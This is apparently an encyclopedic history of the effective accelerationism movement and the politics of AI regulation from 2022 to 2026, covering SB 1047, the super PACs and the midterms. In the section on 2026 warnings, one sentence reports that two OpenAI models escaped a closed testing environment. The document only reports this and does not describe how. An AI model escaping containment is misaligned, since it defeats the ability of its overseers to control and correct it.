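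Ten days after the firing, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offered a compromise in an essay called "My techno-optimism". He had been reading Andreessen's manifesto and agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it was harmful, but he thought AI was different because it might produce minds that surpass ours and escape our control. He called his alternative "d/acc", where the "d" could stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wanted to speed up technologies that make protecting easier than attacking, such as secure software and better defences against infectious disease.

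This resembles Bostrom's recommendation in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* to develop protective technologies early, but without the surveillance and global government that had alarmed bayeslord. Buterin's choice of name suggests that e/acc had become familiar enough for him to change one letter and expect technologists to understand what he was disagreeing with.

On 1 December Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Verdon. In *Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?*, Baker-White (2023) described the movement as "sweeping Silicon Valley", and Verdon told her that anyone creating an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral. Santiago Cortés put the Jezos account at 67,100 followers when the article appeared. That is the only dated count in the published record, so it can't show whether the following was growing. It does show that tens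 of thousands of people followed e/acc's best-known account, though many may have been critics, journalists or people who liked the jokes.

### Alarm and acceleration side by side

| Date | AI alarm | E/acc | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2022 | | Swarthy posts the name | |
| 10 July 2022 | | Verdon and bayeslord publish the *Notes* | |
| 16–17 October 2022 | | Two tweets get 176 and 214 likes | |
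| 11 November 2022 | | | FTX files for bankruptcy |
| 30 November 2022 | | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 26 January 2023 | The New York Post reports warnings that AI could kill everyone | | |
| 30 January 2023 | | A meme gets 1,109 likes | |
| 20 February 2023 | Yudkowsky appears on Bankless | | |
| 3 March 2023 | | Andreessen talks with the founders | LLaMA's weights leak |
| 8 March 2023 | | Grimes's tweet gets 4,206 likes | |
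| 11 March 2023 | | The founders debate Labenz | |
| 14 March 2023 | | | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| **29 March 2023** | **The pause letter and Yudkowsky's TIME article appear** | | |
| 1 May 2023 | Hinton's departure from Google becomes public | | |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety releases the extinction statement | | |
| 6 June 2023 | | Andreessen publishes "Why AI Will Save the World" | |
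| 28 July 2023 | | Business Insider reports "e/acc" in leaders' profiles | |
| 16 October 2023 | | Andreessen publishes the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | |
| 6 November 2023 | | Supporters hold the "Keep AI Open" party | |
| 17 November 2023 | | | OpenAI's board fires Altman |
| 27 November 2023 | | Buterin proposes d/acc | |
| 1 December 2023 | | Forbes names Verdon | |

Before 29 March, e/acc had a growing audience on Twitter and one famous sympathiser. The essays, the press coverage of profiles and the nightclub all came later. This order suggests that e/acc grew faster after the letter, but the table would look much the same if it had grown steadily all year. Journalists often notice a movement some time after it starts growing, and likes on tweets don't measure the same thing as names in profiles.

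### What explains the growth?

The release of ChatGPT best matches the start of the movement's growth. Likes for tweets about e/acc were flat from June to October 2022 and much higher by the end of January 2023, and ChatGPT came out in between. Its popularity alone doesn't explain why anyone would join a movement instead of just using the chatbot, but e/acc already offered enthusiasts a name and an enemy.

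The effect of FTX's collapse is harder to test because it came only nineteen days before ChatGPT's release. Bayeslord called Bankman-Fried's failure a "massive embarrassment" for effective altruists, and Andreessen named him in attacking the AI risk "cult". The scandal made EA easier to mock, but bayeslord also thought it had dashed EA's political hopes, and people have less reason to organise against an opponent who seems to be losing. No supporter has said on record that they joined because of FTX.

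Andreessen's explanation of his June essay is strong evidence about the role of the 2023 alarm, but he is one man and had already taken e/acc's side. Why other investors adopted the label is mostly unknown. Pandey, the engineer who shares the founders' cosmic outlook, told Dodds that he first came across e/acc in May or June 2023, at the height of the alarm. He said he liked it because its ethics matched his own, and he didn't mention the letter or the extinction statement. The alarm may still have caused the discussion in which he heard of e/acc.

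Asparouhova preferred the techlash as an explanation because many supporters didn't work on AI. Besides the shame that followed 2016, she described engineers who despised the caution of their large employers, and a crash in venture capital funding in 2022, in The New Atlantis. E/acc gave such people back some pride. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, published in Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith similarly welcomed Andreessen's manifesto as a cure for the "gloomy 2010s".

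The manifesto's long list of enemies supports Asparouhova's view, and so does Andreessen's complaint about critics who call technology evil. The techlash helps explain who was ready to join e/acc, but it was about six years old when the movement began and can't explain why e/acc took off in 2023 and not in 2019. Some of her examples were also closer to AI than they look. By the spring of 2023, both Notion and Intercom were adding AI to their products, so rules for AI could affect their founders too.

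The crisis at OpenAI came too late to explain most of this growth. Before the board fired Altman, Andreessen had already published both essays, investors had changed their profiles, and supporters had held their party. The crisis may have brought in more people at the end of November, but without follower counts from before and after, nobody can tell how many.

Most likely, ChatGPT started the growth among people whom the techlash had made receptive, and the 2023 alarm then pushed some powerful supporters to campaign more openly. It is much less certain how much e/acc would have grown without the alarm. ChatGPT and the warnings reached the public within a few months of each other, so their effects can't be separated by timing.

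### Grimes's warning

In a Twitter Space in March 2023, Grimes told e/acc's founders, "You are freaking people out." According to The New Atlantis, she said they were making people at non-profits panic and "agitate for government regulation", and that powerful people were watching. If she was right, some of the campaign for regulation was a backlash against accelerationists.

Asparouhova gave only the month, so Grimes may have spoken before or after the pause letter. An early date is plausible because Grimes was already trying to persuade accelerationists to take alignment seriously in a tweet of 8 March. But nobody has shown that e/acc influenced the letter. The Future of Life Institute and Yudkowsky had both worried about AI for years before the movement existed, and GPT-4 gave them a more obvious reason to speak up that month.

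Her warning fits the end of the year better. By December officials in Washington were expressing concern about e/acc's influence, according to Roose, and Peter Park, who ran an AI safety group, called it a "dangerous unaccountable ideology inspired by replacing humanity with AI". That fairly described some of the founders' writing, but not what Tan or Andreessen wanted. Andreessen had been just as selective when he treated bombing data centres as the doomers' programme. Each side could recruit by quoting the other's most frightening writing. Grimes said she deeply disagreed with e/acc, but she agreed to play at its party in November because she wanted the two sides to talk.

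## The 2024 dispute over whether AI safety proposals organised their opponents

In July 2024 Richard Ngo, a researcher who had debated Yudkowsky in 2021, argued that AI safety advocates had helped turn e/acc into a political force, though he didn't think they had created it. The dispute began in the comments under a blog post and was largely about one Californian bill.

### Ngo's argument

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking". He meant that its members tend to do things that greatly increase their power, whatever their motives. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, and try to stop developers from releasing research or model weights. Any effective group does some of this, but Ngo thought safety advocates did more of it than most because they felt great urgency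 and focused on results and on elites.

In his view, the rest of the world defends itself against anyone who seems to be gaining power. Outsiders can't easily tell a good motive from an excuse, so they often judge a proposal by who would end up in control. He listed five kinds of backlash that safety advocates had already faced. The last was an accelerationist movement focused on open-source AI (in this dispute, mostly open-weight models).

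One reader could see how power-seeking might have led to the other four, such as criticism of billionaires' funding, but not how it had led to e/acc. Ngo answered that e/acc had come together to defend open-source AI, partly because safety advocates had attacked it. He granted that e/acc had existed before that as "a group of random twitter anons", but thought this was very different from an organised political force. In his view, safety advocates' hostility to open models was perhaps the biggest single reason e/acc had become such a force.

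Ngo argued that it is much easier to form a movement when you have an enemy. People who disagree about the destiny of the universe can still work together to defeat a bill. He compared this with Silicon Valley's quarrel with the Democrats, which had gone on for about a decade before technologists organised against them. He also thought that enthusiasm for innovation could have taken another political form. Without AI safety as a convenient enemy, people who became accelerationists might have ended up closer to the Republican politician Vivek Ramaswamy, who was strongly against regulation but had no strong views on AI.

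As evidence, Ngo cited e/acc supporters' flags daring the government to "come and take" their GPUs. He also knew several principled libertarians, too mature for online memes, who had moved towards e/acc because they shared its opposition to the Californian bill. When a commenter called Akash asked for more evidence, Ngo said that nothing "legible" came to mind. He was relying on his impressions as one of the few people with many social ties in both camps. That makes him a well-placed witness, but nobody else can check how many libertarians he had met or whether they would have opposed AI regulation anyway.

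Several readers pointed out that Ngo worked at OpenAI, which might benefit from a weaker safety movement. He added a note saying so.

### "Come and take it"

American gun owners use "come and take it" to dare the government to confiscate their weapons. Baker-White reported that posters at the "Keep AI Open" party in November 2023 replaced the gun with neural networks and GPUs. Ngo thought that proposals for governing AI had directly triggered such flags.

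The timing of the party fits, since President Biden had signed an executive order on AI a week earlier, on 30 October. The order required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Regulators find computing power an attractive target because it is easier to control than ideas. The newsletter post *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* quoted a research paper that called computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and noted that very few companies supply it.

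But the slogan "COME AND TAKE IT" may predate the executive order. Know Your Meme's entry on e/acc includes an image with those words but no clear date. The entry counts likes up to about April 2023, and its latest dated example is from 10 March, so the image was probably in circulation by that spring. It could have come just before or just after Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Pirate Wires' *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* listed closing large GPU clusters and tracking GPU sales among the article's demands. Someone who read that list could have imagined the government trying to seize GPUs before there was an executive order.

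The worry behind the flags is older still, since bayeslord made a remark about melting GPUs in May 2022. In December 2022 Verdon joked on Twitter about an e/acc "Christian faction" blessing its GPUs before a training run.

In the founders' conversation with Grimes on 12 March 2023, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), bayeslord objected to the idea that people might need a licence to use an A100, a leading AI chip. Verdon answered that somebody had to resist, or large companies would use the safety movement to get rules that suited them. "You create a resistance," he said. "That's what we're doing." He also wanted a viral "counter-movement". Grimes told them in the same conversation, seventeen days before the pause letter, that they were freaking people out.

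E/acc's founders had therefore chosen their enemy and decided to organise against it before the pause letter or any bill. Verdon was already reacting to the alarm, since he complained that one "vocal leader", evidently Yudkowsky, had been spreading his message "at industrial scale" for the previous few weeks. Ngo's flags are good evidence that fear of losing GPUs helped to unite accelerationists, but weaker evidence that formal proposals caused that fear.

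### The dispute over open weights

Ngo was right that some safety advocates opposed open-weight models. They opposed them because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can add safeguards later or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and keep using it whatever the developer does.

In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, Mowshowitz (2023) thought that safety tests for an open model should cover every version that other people could cheaply make from it. If no open model above a certain level of ability could pass, he thought nobody should release one above that level, and wrote, "That's the whole point." An engineer who built products on open models would have had good reason to see that as a threat.

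Safety researchers differed on whether open models were the main danger. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with seventeen of them, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Four stressed careless development of companies' proprietary models, and one was more worried about misuse of open ones. The sample was small and the interviewer didn't ask everyone about every topic, so these numbers can't show how common either view was. When asked about the field's mistakes, some of the seventeen said it had put people off with extreme views, and some said it had advocated an unhelpful pause.

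Ngo wanted people who expected catastrophe to come from a large laboratory to ignore open-source AI almost entirely. He suggested they make proposals that would not help in perhaps a fifth of the scenarios they feared, because covering that fifth would provoke far more opposition than covering the rest. He expected governments and the public to want rules for the big companies within a few years, unless a fight over open source had made such rules toxic by then.

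Another reader questioned Ngo's picture of open source. Ngo had written about "a random hacker collective" beating the big companies, but the largest supplier of open weights was Meta, whose newest model rivalled the best closed ones. An exemption for open models would also have exempted one of the companies Ngo thought governments should regulate.

### Would accelerationists have fought anyway?

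Akash thought accelerationists would have organised even if safety advocates had never mentioned open source, because e/acc defends open models only as a means to faster progress. Somebody would eventually have proposed a rule that slowed AI, and accelerationists would have organised against that. Ngo replied that this reasoning was much too weak to justify Akash's confidence. People can hold a grievance for years without acting on it.

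A second commenter suspected that e/acc had looked for lasting disagreements with safety advocates from the start. On this view, the same fight would have happened, though perhaps more slowly, unless safety advocates had promised that open models would be fine forever. The safety movement also could not have kept everyone quiet. Hinton, whom no campaign directed, had compared releasing open models to giving everyone nuclear weapons. The commenter admitted that hindsight might make the conflict look more inevitable than it was. The March 2023 transcript supports this commenter. When Grimes asked the founders to be gentler, Verdon wondered why they should "pull our punches" just as the movement was gaining traction.

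Biden's order is a rough test of how accelerationists reacted to a mild proposal. It didn't ban any models or require licences, and no company had yet trained a model large enough to trigger the reporting rule. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers who favour openness, thought it was, on balance, good news for their side. Yet Mowshowitz collected furious reactions. One critic accused the government of limiting "the amount of Math you are allowed to do". Suhail Doshi, the founder of an AI image company, pledged at least $100,000 towards a lawsuit.

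If a duty to file reports could provoke this reaction, more modest proposals would probably not have avoided a backlash. But many critics were less angry about the reports than about where they might lead. One called regulation a "one-way ratchet" that starts out reasonable and only ever tightens. Mowshowitz thought these critics had misread the order, but also wrote that he hoped it would lead to real limits on AI. Ngo's argument therefore partly holds, since even a small step looks threatening when its supporters have said how much further they want to go.

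Free-market groups had other objections, some unrelated to open models. In *Chilson Testimony*, Chilson (2024) told a congressional hearing that the order's worst fault was imposing new burdens without authority from Congress, a complaint a libertarian could make about an order on almost any subject.

A later commenter, reviewing Ngo's post, thought he had greatly underestimated how hard it was to keep AI safety out of party politics, because Americans are so thoroughly sorted into two camps that any prominent issue tends to divide them. The journalist Matthew Yglesias had made a similar point in October 2023, suggesting that reporters shouldn't cover the administration's safety work much, because Republicans would oppose it if it became well known. If they are right, a movement that needs public attention to pass laws will also attract opponents, however carefully it words its proposals.

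### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047, in February 2024. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten based on accounts from anonymous supporters, names three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety; the youth group Encode Justice; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit that wanted the state to provide computing power for public-interest research.

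The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, described its main requirements as they stood that July:

- Developers would have to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to build weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure.
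- They could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such "critical harm".
- They would undergo yearly audits, report safety incidents, and certify to a new state office, under penalty of perjury, that they had complied.

Wiener called the bill a "light touch". He said the attorney general could sue only if a developer had failed to test a model or reduce its risks and a catastrophe then happened. Opponents found the standards vague and feared that developers would be liable for what customers did with modified versions of their models. Liability mattered most for open-weight models, because their developers can't supervise how strangers modify them. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open development, warned that the bill would make start-ups more dependent on proprietary systems. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, supported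 the aim of making developers more accountable but thought the bill ignored models built by public bodies and groups of researchers.

The state Senate approved an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May. Wiener accepted many amendments, and both houses passed the final bill in late August by roughly three to one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

### Who drove the opposition?

The campaign against SB 1047 was much broader than e/acc. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quoted opposition letters from Meta and Google, and from Y Combinator with more than 130 start-up founders. OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill. The National Venture Capital Association opposed it on behalf of investors in general in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024). In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor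 Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), policy groups that said they came from across the political spectrum acknowledged Wiener's amendments but rejected any regulation of how developers build models.

Accelerationists were nevertheless prominent. Andreessen and Tan had both adopted the e/acc label, and their organisations were among the bill's loudest opponents. According to Lovely's critical article *Lies and deception*, Andreessen's firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and urged voters to contact politicians. Tan saw a list of the bill's backers with ties to effective altruism and commented, "EA just doing EA things", a jibe in keeping with the founders' conversations in 2022.

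The formal arguments were much more conventional. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in technology. The firm's fourteen-page letter also argued that the bill favoured closed models over open ones, according to Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047* (2024). But Google and OpenAI were trying to defeat the bill, which makes it hard to argue that it was a plot by the big closed-model companies. Anthropic, another closed-model company, supported it only after amendments.

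Nobody can cleanly separate accelerationists from investors when the same people were both. But most of the opponents would still have had reasons to oppose the bill if e/acc had never existed. Meta and Google, for example, would have disliked audits anyway. Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had helped to write the bill, said venture capitalists would probably oppose it "irrespective of its content". Akash makes the same argument, but Hendrycks was a sponsor of the bill and had an interest in saying that no concession would have worked.

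Some opponents were more open to compromise. After the veto, the policy writer Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, called the safety movement a long-term friend of people who want technological progress. He suggested splitting the bill into smaller pieces on audits, whistleblowers or transparency. In 2025 California enacted a narrower law by Wiener, built around transparency. This fits Ngo's advice to ask for less, though other things had changed by then.

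It is also unclear whether the campaign persuaded Newsom. His veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones could be just as dangerous. No accelerationist wanted him to regulate small models as well. The bill's supporters didn't believe him, and *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* suggests that he was repaying wealthy allies. It points mainly to the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election, but the blogger admits not fully understanding why Conway opposed the bill.

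The wider public had not turned against AI safety. Californians backed SB 1047 by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, and technology workers were also strongly in favour. There is much clearer evidence that the bill led companies, investors and policy groups to organise than that it created new accelerationists.

### Investors' reasons for turning to Trump

Ngo feared that the backlash might lead directly to a Trump White House strongly opposed to regulating AI. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* also attributed the industry's support for Trump to its wish to accelerate. But the investors' own explanations in 2024 covered much more than AI.

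Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz published "The Little Tech Agenda" in early July. "Little Tech" was their name for start-ups, which they thought government was hurting while it favoured large companies. Later that month they said on their podcast that they would support Trump. They had several complaints:

- **Cryptocurrency.** They accused regulators of using investigations and lawsuits to cripple blockchain companies, in which their firm had invested heavily.
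- **Antitrust.** They objected to officials blocking large companies from buying start-ups. Such sales are one of the main ways that founders and investors get their money back.
- **Taxes.** Biden wanted households worth more than $100 million to pay a minimum tax that counted unrealised gains, meaning increases in the value of assets they had not sold. Founders can be very rich on paper and have little cash, and the two investors thought the tax would destroy start-ups and venture capital.
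- **AI.** They expected regulators to treat AI companies as they had treated cryptocurrency companies.

The first three complaints have nothing to do with AI safety, and they would have given the two men strong reasons to back Trump even if nobody had warned that AI could cause extinction. Their complaint about AI also came partly from their experience with cryptocurrency.

In December 2024, Andreessen gave AI a larger role in his explanation, telling the journalist Bari Weiss that he and Horowitz had decided to endorse Trump after alarming meetings about AI with Biden's officials in May. He said the officials expected a few large companies, closely tied to the government, to control the technology. If his account is accurate, fear of concentrated power over AI did help to change his politics, as Ngo's theory would predict. But he gave this account after Trump had won the election, and the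 tax had been far more prominent in his explanation in July.

### Rhetoric, proposals and power

People who blame AI safety advocates for creating their own opponents can mean at least three things. Predictions of extinction may have frightened or annoyed people. Proposals such as SB 1047 may have threatened people's work or money. Or the advocates may have seemed to be gaining too much power, whatever they predicted or proposed. Ngo's argument is about the proposals and the power, and he said little against the predictions.

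These causes often overlap. Yudkowsky's example of melting GPUs illustrated a prediction, but it also sounded like a proposal and implied enormous power for whoever carried it out. Commenters under Ngo's post argued at length over whether such plans could fairly be called taking over the world. Ngo thought the intention hardly mattered, because private citizens who could overrule every government would alarm people even if they meant to use that power only once.

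The objections to SB 1047 are easier to separate. The bill concerned weapons and infrastructure, and its critics mostly attacked its standards, its penalties and its effects on open models. Tan's remark about EA was a complaint about who was behind the bill. The AI entrepreneur Daniel Jeffries made both kinds of objection when he told Goldman that nobody wanted "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim". The extinction warnings of 2023 may have helped to get the bill written, but most of its opponents could have objected to its requirements without having heard those warnings.

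The three causes also call for different remedies. Safety advocates should have spoken less or more calmly if their predictions were the problem, and asked for less if their proposals were. To counter the appearance of seeking power, Ngo recommended doing more work that people would see as legitimate, such as preventing anyone from gaining too much control over AI. He also recommended informing the public, which the signatories of the extinction statement thought they were doing.

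## Accelerationist politics and the fading of the label, 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2025, accelerationists had much of what they wanted from the US government. Vice President JD Vance had dismissed worries about AI safety in front of world leaders, President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws, and Andreessen was helping to fund election campaigns. Yet fewer people seemed to be calling themselves e/acc. Andreessen clearly links the movement to the campaigns, but there is much less evidence that the movement influenced government policy.

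### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office. In the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*, he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. According to the law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), he wanted American AI to set the world's standard, governments to avoid excessive regulation, developers to keep ideological bias out of AI, and workers to share in the growth.

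The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) treated Vance's speech as an attack on European rules. Andreessen had complained to e/acc's founders about the same rules two years earlier, and the founders would have liked Vance's remarks on regulation. Their *Notes* contain nothing like Vance's promise to workers.

Most of the documented links between Vance and e/acc run through Andreessen. In July 2024, when Trump chose Vance as his running mate, 404 Media reported that Andreessen had helped fund Vance's venture capital firm, Narya Capital, in 2020. The same article described self-declared effective accelerationists as thrilled that Trump had picked Vance. Five weeks after the Paris speech, Vance spoke at a summit held by Andreessen's firm and thanked "Ben and Marc" at the start, according to the official text, *Remarks by the Vice President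 at the American Dynamism Summit* (Vance, 2025).

A reporter had suggested that the Paris speech exposed a conflict between "techno-optimists" and the populists in Trump's coalition. Vance replied at the summit that he was a "proud member of both tribes", according to The Washington Times (2025). He thus accepted a label that Andreessen had used for his manifesto. This does not show that Vance had read the manifesto or anything by Verdon. He had worked in venture capital, and a venture capitalist could easily dislike regulation without drawing on a philosophy of thermodynamics.

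### The Action Plan and the order against state laws

Trump announced his AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, along with three executive orders. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an essay hostile to the plan, summarised the orders' aims as clearing the way for AI infrastructure, preventing "Woke AI" and helping companies export American systems. Accelerationists would want data centres built faster, as would any company waiting for permission to build one. There is no good evidence that e/acc's founders or texts influenced the plan, so the only connection is a shared attitude.

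After Congress refused to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Trump used a December 2025 order to try to get much the same result without a new law. The order challenged voters in states as politically different as California and South Dakota, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*.

A post on the blog The Greek Courier (2026) attributed the order mainly to an ally of Musk and Thiel who had persuaded Trump to take the industry's side. This was evidently David Sacks, an investor who advised Trump on AI. Having a similar outlook to Andreessen and Tan doesn't make Sacks a member of their movement, though people who follow the subject often class him with them. The industry's own argument was practical, since companies did not want to follow different rules in every state. Competition with China was a separate cause, which Trump cited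 when he signed the order: "We have to be unified. China is unified."

### Leading the Future

Much better evidence links e/acc to Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future* (Urwin, 2025) described the industry's new super PACs as a way to elect allies who would block strict regulation and speed up AI adoption.

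*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. GZERO Media also named Lonsdale as a backer. Andreessen had put "e/acc" in his profile, and Lonsdale had praised the movement on his podcast. By spring 2026 the network had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

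Leading the Future's programme was more conventional than the philosophy of e/acc's founders. According to Gage, the network believed that AI would bring abundance, that regulation protects established companies, and that one federal law should override state laws. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht explained that its backers hoped to copy Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent heavily against a few politicians to frighten the rest. The network might therefore look much the same if its donors had never heard of e/acc.

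Leading the Future's choice of Alex Bores as an early target gives some support to Ngo's argument that safety proposals helped to organise their opponents. Bores, who was running for Congress in New York, was responsible for the state's AI safety law. But the attacks also helped Bores, who used them to raise his profile and received donations and support from people who objected to them.

Leicht wrote this in the spring of 2026, when Bores might still have lost, and warned that safety advocates had an interest in exaggerating the effect. The criticism was friendly, since Leicht wanted accelerationism to moderate and survive. Leicht's general complaint was that accelerationists had spent their money fighting safety advocates and done nothing about the much larger public anger over AI.

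### What happened to the e/acc label?

Several people who discussed e/acc on LessWrong in 2026 thought it was finished. One commenter called it a brief meme that had died, citing the end of large meetups in London, although smaller ones continued under other names. An essayist wrote that Twitter users and the hosts of popular technology podcasts hardly mentioned e/acc any more, and placed its peak in the summer of 2024.

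Another participant doubted that there had ever been much of a movement. This person had spoken to about three supporters, each with different beliefs, and suspected that journalists had made e/acc seem bigger than it was because they wanted an opponent for AI safety researchers. A recent documentary had given Verdon substantial screen time, which fits that suspicion but also shows that e/acc hadn't vanished from public view.

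The participants explained the decline in several ways. One explanation was that supporters had nothing to do except post, whereas lasting movements give their members work that sets them apart. Another was that e/acc had won. Its supporters had wanted a government that left technology companies alone, and once they got one they had less to demand. The essayist thought believing in AI no longer made anyone special. In 2023 it marked someone as part of a small group that saw what was coming, but by 2026 everyone knew AI was important, and many people associated it with mediocre products and fear for their jobs.

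They also disagreed about what e/acc had been reacting to. One commenter saw it as more a product of right-wing politics than a response to AI risk. On this view, people who already resented progressive moralising heard their political rivals worrying about AI and took the opposite side. Others thought it was mainly a backlash against AI safety, or that most supporters had no particular politics and liked new technology.

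The right-wing explanation doesn't fit the founding very well, since bayeslord was arguing with Yudkowsky's GPU example before the movement had a name. Tan, who called himself a moderate Democrat, doesn't fit that explanation either. It may better explain people who joined in 2024, when technology investors were moving towards Trump.

One self-described member, inspired by Verdon, denied that the movement had disappeared. This member knew many others on Twitter and said that they didn't always use the label, and that outsiders could easily miss them because they were decentralised and often disagreed with one another. A sympathetic commenter likewise thought that many people in technology would turn out to hold e/acc views if asked, but that they spent less time writing about AI than safety advocates did. Verdon had also recently represented e/acc in a debate with Buterin.

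These are all impressions, and most came from a forum whose users have argued with e/acc since it began. One person's knowledge of London meetups can't show what happened in San Francisco. Nobody has published a count of profiles with the label, either for this period or for when it was growing.

Political writers' vocabulary also suggests that the label had faded. Gage divided AI politics into six factions, none of them called e/acc, and put Andreessen's network in the "Tech Right". Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated politicians from "AI Skeptic" to "AI Booster", and TIME's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) referred to "pro-acceleration groups". By then, a politician or donor could support faster AI without adopting e/acc's name, jokes or ideas about physics.

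### Louder warnings and a softer president

Warnings about AI became much louder in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, shortly after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment. If such warnings mostly strengthen the people who oppose them, accelerationists should have done well that year.

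In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the post got more than 100 million views within days. A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views. Several of Coxon's former colleagues publicly supported his warning. Within about two days, Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

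Some of the reaction was hostile. On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Six days later a column in the Washington Examiner, *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* (Doescher, 2026), accused Democrats of marching "in lockstep" behind AI executives who wanted regulation. Andreessen had earlier dismissed attempts to tell the public about AI risk as "propaganda", according to Transformer.

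Despite this reaction, Trump still accepted some restrictions. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind its main rival, according to Reuters. But later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

The president's position had also begun to soften before the loudest warnings. By March 2026 he was supporting some rules on child safety and on the electricity costs of data centres, according to Dispatches. On 2 June he signed an order requiring officials to assess powerful new models and giving them 30 days for a security analysis before the general release of any model they judged to be covered. The order came before both the July letter and Coxon's resignation, so neither can have caused it.

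The abilities of the newest models are a more likely cause. In April Anthropic had delayed the general release of Mythos, a model good enough at hacking to worry the company, and given it first to selected organisations so they could prepare their defences. This was also a warning from an AI developer, but security experts could test the attacks for themselves, and Republicans who thought extinction was science fiction could still worry about cyberattacks.

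In April, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk from AI. The attack did not seem to win the accelerationists public support, even though it seemed to fit Andreessen's 2023 warning that people who believed the world was ending "would do anything". Safety groups condemned the attack, but Transformer found many social media users cheering it on, apparently out of anger at rich executives.

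### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November by wide margins, and Leading the Future did badly. According to Gage, it lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counted only one competitive race, for the Senate in South Carolina, which the group also lost. The counts probably differ because Gage and Hashim disagree about which races were competitive, and even three is a small number.

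Results for Public First, a rival network that Anthropic helped fund, also depended on party. Most of its Republicans lost and its Democrats won, including Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and will now be able to propose AI laws in Congress. Groups that attacked candidates for siding with the AI industry did better, since all eleven of their targets lost. Gage cautioned that most of those targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so the effect of the spending is hard to separate from the national swing.

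The industry also faced better-funded opponents. According to Gage's figures, AI-focused super PACs favoring safety or stricter control spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million by the Tech Right. In 2024 accelerationists could plausibly see themselves as wealthy investors opposing a few non-profits, but by 2026 an AI company was helping to fund the other side.

The cryptocurrency industry also did badly in the midterms. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million supported losing candidates. Nobody had been warning that cryptocurrency might cause human extinction, so AI alarm can't explain those losses. The Democratic victory, and perhaps a general dislike of technology money, could explain why both industries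 did badly.

Data centres mattered far more to voters than AI catastrophe did. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that communities voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and that Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darline Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline" and accusing her of neglecting the cost of living. In a Gallup survey that May, reported by Newsweek, seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their own community.

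Lichtenberg cited three polling organisations that found opinion on data centres turning against the industry in February and March 2026, several months before Coxon's warning. Coxon's post may have spread so widely partly because people were already angry. Existential risk, by contrast, came last among public concerns about AI in a 2025 poll that Transformer cited, behind worries such as lost jobs and cyberattacks.

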